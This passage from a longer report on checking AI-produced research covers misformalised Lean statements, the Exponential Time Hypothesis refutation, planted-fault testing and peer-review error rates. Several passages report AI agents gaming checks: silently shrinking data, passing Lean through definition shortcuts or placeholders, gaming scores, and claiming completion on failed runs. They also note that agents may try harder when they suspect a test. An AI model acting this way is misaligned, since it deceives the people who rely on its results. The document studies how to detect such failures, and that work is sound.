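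| Level | What went wrong | Example | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The informal statement was clear, but the formal one says something else | "All coefficients are odd" was applied to infinitely many coefficients, including the zeros after the last term | 252 |
| Underspecified | The informal statement left out something that experts take for granted | A question meant for sufficiently large numbers was formalised for all numbers | 23 |
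| Source | The informal statement was not what its author intended | A problem by Paul Erdős lacked an upper limit, which made it trivial | 16 |

In the translation example, no polynomial could meet the condition, because zero is even. A Lean expert can often fix such a mistake without knowing much about the problem. Source errors are usually harder to fix, because even a perfect translation of the text would be wrong.

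Automatic provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in the collection, and people who inspect the results mostly find misformalisations. We would expect this if few open problems are within a prover's reach. If 5 statements in 100 contain a mistake that makes them easy to disprove, and 1 in 100 is a real conjecture that the prover can disprove, then five out of six disproofs would be of misformalised statements. That share should fall as provers improve. Of the first fixed set of 100 open problems, 17 now count as solved, though three of these turned out to have been settled already.

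An audit of a separate set of 100 statements, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that did not match their informal versions. Four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The other seven differed slightly in meaning but were still valid problems and at least as hard.

People can reduce the risk by agreeing on the formal statement before anyone has a proof or disproof. In 2026 Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain maps defined by polynomials can always be reversed by other polynomials. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a formal version of the conjecture, and a Lean proof confirmed that the counterexample disproves that version. Nobody could have adjusted it to suit the counterexample, although it could still have contained an older mistake.

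*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar precaution in a system that formalises research papers. Before other agents start on the proofs, one agent compares each formal target with the theorem in the original paper. It can report a mismatch but can't edit the text.

### When the hypotheses contradict each other

Another early statement in CombiBench, which also contained the problem with the red points, shows how a small mistake can make everything provable. The problem is about an endless repeating sequence of the letters *a* and *b*. For example, *abbabbabb*… has period 3, because shifting it by three places leaves it unchanged. In the problem, the smallest period *N* is greater than 2^*n* for some positive whole number *n*, and the task is to prove that at least *n* short strings of letters have a certain property.

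To express that *N* is the smallest period, the formal version says that no whole number below *N* is a period. This leads to a contradiction:

1. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and *N* is at least 3, so the hypothesis implies that 0 is not a period.
2. Shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every sequence.

Anything follows from a contradiction. An AI model used the one in the theorem's hypotheses to prove the theorem in a few lines, without considering any strings. The same lines would prove that a million strings have the property, or that none do. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the conclusion follows from the hypotheses. The statement should have excluded only periods greater than 0 and less than *N*.

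A program can look for such contradictions automatically, as the vacuity checks do for hardware. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, or to find values that meet the hypotheses but break the conclusion. They ran these and other checks on 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify. Half of these (199) were statements that one collection had included as axioms instead of leaving them to be proved. The versions overlap a lot, so dividing 398 by 10,000 would not give the share of faulty problems.

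These programs can't check whether a consistent statement has the intended meaning. The researchers also asked language models to look for mismatches in 92 problems, many with known errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors, but about 70% of its reports were false alarms.

### Trying to prove too much

Contradictory hypotheses can also come from earlier papers. In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) proved that every positive quaternionic Kähler manifold, a kind of curved space, is on a known list up to quaternionic dimension 14 (56 ordinary dimensions). They also wrote about 240,000 lines of Lean as an additional check.

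Lean's library lacks much of the geometry needed for the formal proof, so the proof took results from the literature as hypotheses. At one stage it had 48. If one was false, or if they contradicted each other, the main theorem might have followed for the wrong reason.

To look for this, the researchers gave an agent running GPT-6 Astra several hours to either prove the conjecture in dimension 15, which they believed was out of reach, or find a counterexample to one of the 48 results. Contradictory hypotheses can be used to prove anything, so a proof in dimension 15 would have been a warning sign.

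The agent did not prove dimension 15, but it found false claims in two of the 48 results. One repeated a mistake in the literature, and the other did not match its source. The researchers corrected both and note that deriving a formal contradiction from either mistake would have been hard.

The failure to prove dimension 15 therefore revealed no problem, even though the hypotheses contained two errors. This suggests that trying to prove too much is not a very sensitive way to detect errors. Looking for counterexamples to the individual results was more productive.

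Daura Serrano and colleagues then had an agent prove many of the borrowed results in Lean, which left at most 17 still unproved there. The formal proof also depends on about 500 definitions, and they estimate that 40 to 50 would take significant work to verify. They have not formally constructed a space that satisfies the definitions. Doing so would show that the theorem applies to something. They consider a serious error possible but unlikely, partly because the formal argument follows an ordinary proof that people have checked.

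### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation, found by its AI, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the main assumptions in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem SAT solvers are used on when each condition involves at most three yes-or-no variables. The earlier dinner-guest puzzle is a tiny example of 3-SAT.

With *n* variables there are 2^*n* combinations to try. Computer scientists knew faster methods, but their worst-case running time still grew by a fixed factor with each extra variable. The hypothesis was that this is unavoidable because, for some constant *c* greater than 1, no algorithm can solve every case in about *c*^*n* steps. The refutation shows that for every *c* greater than 1, however close to 1, some algorithm can.

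The hypothesis was that no fast algorithm exists, and this refutation supplies one that other people can study. A failed replication, by contrast, rests on a null result.

OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, which rules out gaps in the proof of the formal statement. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Simpler proofs make it easier for people to confirm that the result refutes the usual hypothesis and not a misformalised version.

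Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) also refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so a mistake in OpenAI's work could not have carried over into it. The hypothesis is false, and so is a stronger version that many researchers had used. Whether P equals NP is still open, as The New York Times noted in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). An algorithm can be faster than every exponential *c*^*n* and still not run in polynomial time.

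Many papers had proved that some other problem is hard if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Those theorems are still correct, but they now hold vacuously, so they no longer give any reason to believe the problems are hard.

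## Which checks expose a broken run, and what does each miss?

The agent that tested the billing program could have discovered its mistake in about a minute by copying the project, deleting the billing program from the copy and running the script there. The script would still have printed "0 failed" without the program, so that result can't be evidence about the program.

Removing the supposed cause also works as a check on experiments. A team can train an image model twice from the same random starting values, once with compression and once without. The two accuracies should differ a little, if only in the last decimal places. If they are identical, the compression setting probably did nothing.

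This check can miss a useless test. Suppose the script found all forty tests, but the tests only cut the connection and never counted the charges. Without the billing program they would crash, so the result would seem to depend on the program, yet the script could never detect a double charge. A planted double charge would expose that fault. The other common checks have gaps of their own:

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
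|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | A method that detects nothing, or loses what it detects before the report | Weakness against faults unlike the planted ones | Minutes for one, days for twenty good ones |
| Inert baseline | Credit for doing nothing | Credit for useless activity | One cheap run |
| Removing the supposed cause | A result that doesn't depend on the thing under test | A method that needs the target but can't see its flaws | One more run |
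| Trace showing that the method reached its target | Skipped files, empty inputs, attacks that never arrived | A method that arrives and notices nothing | A little logging code |
| Checkable certificate | Errors in a search or proof | A wrong or contradictory statement of the problem | Low if the tool already produces one, otherwise high |
| Independent method | Errors that only one method makes | Errors that both make | Up to twice the work |
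| Blinding | Uneven checking of welcome and unwelcome results | Faults that nobody thinks to look for | Little money, some inconvenience |
| Review | Conclusions that don't follow, reports that don't match the work | Most errors, if the reviewer sees only the report | Hours of an expert's time, or a cheap model run |

A planted fault, a removal or a trace would each have exposed the misspelt path. Blinding would have made no difference. An inert baseline would have shown that an empty test folder also prints "0 failed". That is a reason to distrust the number, but it doesn't show that this run was empty.

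### Traces, certificates and second methods

A trace is most useful if the agent didn't write it. "I ran all forty tests" is part of the agent's report, whereas a payment server's record of forty broken connections is evidence that the tests reached the server. The reader also needs to know what number to expect. *Beyond Execution* (Yu et al., 2026) describes research agents that silently shrink a data set, cut training short or replace a failed component with a lookup function. The code then runs without errors. A line saying "1,200 rows loaded" exposes the smaller data set only to a reader who knows that the original has 60,000 rows.

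A certificate, such as a formal proof, can pass its checking program without establishing the intended result. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites two studies of proofs that models wrote in Lean. In one, a group of agents got 34 of 71 tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. In the other, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, which exposes the placeholder. The list doesn't expose the shortcut, because the altered definition changes the statement being proved and the proof of that statement is valid.

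A second method adds less than it seems to if it fails in the same cases as the first. In one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, nine AI judges from seven model families shared so many errors that they were equivalent to about two independent votes. The design-effect formula used earlier for clustered prompts gives a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. A person and an agent may share fewer errors. In another study they cite, an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides.

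### Designing planted faults

One planted fault is enough to expose a run that can't detect anything. Estimating the sensitivity of a working run takes more. If a method has sensitivity *s* and the planted faults are independent, it finds all *n* of them with probability *s*^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.86 for 20 out of 20. The bound falls quickly if the method misses any:

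| Planted faults found | 95% lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.78 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.72 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

These bounds hold only for the kinds of fault the tester planted. Twenty copies of the same mistake in twenty files count as little more than one fault, because a method that recognises one will probably recognise them all. If the tester instead plants five faults of each of four kinds and the method finds all 20, the 0.86 bound applies to that mixture, but the bound for any single kind is only 0.55.

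A tester should plant a fault where real faults arise, so that it has to pass through every stage to reach the report. In the billing case there are at least five stages: the script opens the test files, the tests cut the connection, the program charges the customer, a test counts the charges, and the script adds up the failures. Planting a double charge in the program itself tests all five. If it doesn't appear in the report, the tester can locate the break by planting faults at later stages, such as giving the counting stage a list of payments with a duplicate or giving the last stage a failed test. These later faults skip the earlier stages, so they are poor substitutes for the first one, as the gravitational-wave physicists found when a filter discarded their fake signal before the main search could list it.

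An agent that can recognise planted faults can find all 20 and still be bad at finding real ones. The easiest giveaway is the project's version history, where twenty recent edits by the same person stand out. Comparing the code with a public copy would also reveal the faults. The tester should remove the history, match the style of the surrounding code and keep the list of faults where the agent can't read it. Running the agent's finished test script on faulty copies that the agent never sees is safer still. This tests only the script, so an agent that reads code and reports its opinion needs faults in the code it reads.

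The agent may also work harder if it suspects a test. Planting faults in randomly chosen ordinary jobs makes this less of a problem than running a special exercise once a year. Somebody must then make sure no planted fault gets shipped, which is another reason to use throwaway copies.

The tester should decide in advance what counts as finding a fault. For example, "This file handles retries in a risky way" might or might not refer to a planted bug that charges a customer twice, and a tester who hopes for a good score will be tempted to accept it. The tester should also count false alarms, because a scanner that flags every line will find every planted fault.

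Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults a method missed, much as marked fish help estimate the size of a population. When the method finds no real faults, this estimate is zero even if the method finds only a tenth of the planted ones, so the lower bound on its sensitivity is more useful.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Most of the evidence comes from mutation testing and is mixed. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found that tests detected automatically generated mutants about as easily as real faults. Faults planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones. But the real faults came from a single program.

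In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults from five Java programs. They found that 73% were *coupled* to common kinds of mutant, which means roughly that tests that catch those mutants would also catch the real fault. The other 27% had no such mutant counterpart. Tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even when they covered the same amount of code.

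*Mutations: How Close Are They to Real Faults?* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) compared the code changes in mutations with those in real bug fixes. Across many projects in four programming languages, a typical bug fix changed three or four tokens (the smallest units of code, such as a name or an operator) and seldom matched any traditional mutation. The two 2014 results are compatible, because the same test can catch two faults that look nothing alike.

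Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) disagreed more directly in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* They argued that much of the reported correlation came from test suite size, since larger suites kill more mutants and also detect more real faults. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was weak, but those with the highest mutation scores still detected significantly more real faults than random ones.

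Studies of fuzzing give a stronger warning. For *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with artificial bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The programs also contained 50 natural bugs already in public vulnerability records. The fuzzers found many of the artificial bugs but none of the natural ones, possibly because the artificial bugs were much closer to code that fuzzers reach easily. Artificial bugs inserted with newer tools were harder to find than earlier ones, but still easier than the natural bugs.

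If the 50 natural bugs were independent, finding none of them would put the fuzzers' sensitivity to such bugs at 6% or less. Measuring sensitivity with the artificial bugs could have given a much higher figure.

Hand-planted faults were too hard in one study and artificial bugs were too easy in another, so a tester can't correct the score by always adjusting it in the same direction. Taking the faults from real mistakes is more promising. *FixReverter* (2022) inserts bugs by undoing code patterns that programmers typically add to fix bugs. A company can do the same by hand with its own old bugs. Public bugs are riskier for testing AI models, which may remember them from training.

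Realism matters much less if the method finds nothing, since a billing script that misses even a crude double charge is broken.

### Review as a check

Medical journals have tested peer review by planting errors in papers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference.

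Gusev and Bernal Neira describe two 1998 trials in which reviewers missed most of the flaws deliberately inserted in papers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight weaknesses in a paper, and 221 reviewers found two on average; 16% found none. Baxt and colleagues inserted ten major errors, and 203 reviewers found about a third of them. Of those 203 reviewers, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

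Reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the inserted errors. If a paper has one major error and a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing it, a review that doesn't mention it has a likelihood ratio of 0.71. A clean review would then lower a 30% estimate of the chance of such an error to only 23%.

A favourable review deserves even less trust than the average suggests. The error that Schroter and colleagues' reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, where the way patients were assigned to groups could favour one treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject. The gap exists partly because noticing the error was a reason to reject, but a favourable review is still more likely than a rejection to come from someone who missed it.

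Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods.

The reviewers in these trials saw only the paper. Giving them the records of the work should help, and *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested this with AI reviewers and planted faults. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, reviewers with the logs caught nearly all the execution failures but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. This is probably because a crashed program usually leaves an error in the log, while a program that runs the wrong analysis leaves a normal log.

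*Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 sets of code and data produced by research agents and found at least one mismatch between claims and code in 28 of them. The most common kinds were substantial differences between the method described and the method used (10 cases) and information from the test data leaking into training (7 cases). In eight of the sets, rerunning the code reproduced the published numbers even though the code didn't support the claims. A check that compared the claims with the code without running it caught seven of those eight.

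AI reviewers did worse on theoretical papers with no code to run or logs to read. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped identify or correct. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. The test covered only four papers, and more capable models have come out since it appeared in June 2026.

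Reading the agent's own notes is an easy way to review a run. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports four incidents in which agents gamed their scores. In two of them, the agents had described the exploit in their reports before the operator noticed it in the scores. Notes can also reveal a broken check. Two agents reported that the program they were given to verify their work crashed because it still contained placeholders. The final message alone is much less useful. In another study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete.

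### An audit from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the billing program asks again, this time with controls. All the numbers here are invented.

The request defines a double charge as two completed payments for one order in the bank's test system. A payment involves ten messages, and the connection can drop at four points around each, so the agent has 40 tests. A colleague makes 40 faulty copies of the program, each with a different double-charge fault. Half the faults come from old bugs in the company's records, and half are the colleague's own. The colleague mixes the copies, sets 20 aside and hides all 40 from the agent.

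When the agent delivers its script, the colleague runs it on the first 20 faulty copies. The script prints "0 failed" for every one. The log shows "0 of 40 test files opened", so the agent finds the extra "s" and removes it.

The script now detects 17 of the 20. It misses the other three because the second charge arrives 30 seconds after the connection drops, and the tests stop checking after 10. The agent extends the wait to two minutes, and the script detects all 20. The agent has just adjusted the script to these faults, so this score isn't a fair measure of sensitivity. The colleague therefore runs the finished script on the 20 copies set aside, and it detects 19. The one it misses charges twice only if the connection drops twice during the same payment.

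The colleague then runs the script on the real program, and all forty tests pass. A separate negative control would add little, because a script that always reported a double charge would have reported one in this run.

The agent should hand over:

- the definition of a double charge and the list of forty moments it tested;
- the exact versions of the program and the script, with a command that runs them again;
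- a log from the bank's test system showing forty interrupted payments, along with any tests that the script skipped;
- every change it made to the script after seeing a result, and the reason for it;
- what it did not test, such as two interruptions in one payment or two servers handling the same order.

The colleague adds the scores on the planted faults. The developer can then replace "no bug found" with "no double charge in 40 of 40 single interruptions, using a script that caught 19 of 20 planted faults". The lower bound on sensitivity is 0.78. If the developer had thought there was a 10% chance of a bug like the planted ones, a clean result at that sensitivity would lower it to about 2%. The original report should have left it at 10%. The missed fault also suggests testing double interruptions next.

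Of the 24 research systems covered by *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without these, an outsider can read what a system is designed to do but can't check what happened in a particular run.

### Controls on a small budget

Forty faulty copies may take more work than the audit itself. People already spend a lot of time on checking, even though a common objection to controls is that nobody has time for them. In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time they save checking its output.

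Whether a control is worth its cost depends on how much a missed flaw would cost. In the invented company that tested 1,000 programs, 60 of the 784 clean results hid a flaw because the run was broken. A planted fault would expose the broken runs, and repeating them properly would find about 54 of the 60 flaws. If each flaw would otherwise cost £10,000, the control saves about £690 per clean result, which is often more than the cost of one planted fault and a rerun. If each flaw would cost only £50, the saving is about £3.40, and the control probably isn't worth its cost.

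For someone who can afford only a few checks, a sensible order would be:

1. **Compare the number of items checked with the number expected.** This takes minutes and catches skipped files, missing data and attacks that never arrived.
2. **Plant one obvious fault and see whether it reaches the report.** No other single check covers so much of the path.
3. **Remove the target and run the method again.** This needs no knowledge of what a realistic fault looks like.
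4. **Give the code, logs and report to a second model and ask for mismatches.** A person should look at whatever it finds, but silence from the model is weak evidence.
5. **Plant about twenty varied, hidden faults.** This is worth the effort if the same method will run many times, because the cost is spread over all the runs.
6. **Repeat the work with an independent method.** This costs the most, and is mainly for decisions that are hard to reverse.

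This order is a judgement, since no study seems to have compared these checks at equal effort. Two other checks, certificates and blinding, come first where they are available. A solver that can already write a certificate should do so, because running the checker usually takes little effort. Blinding takes almost no effort if the result is a single number that software can hide until the analysis is final.
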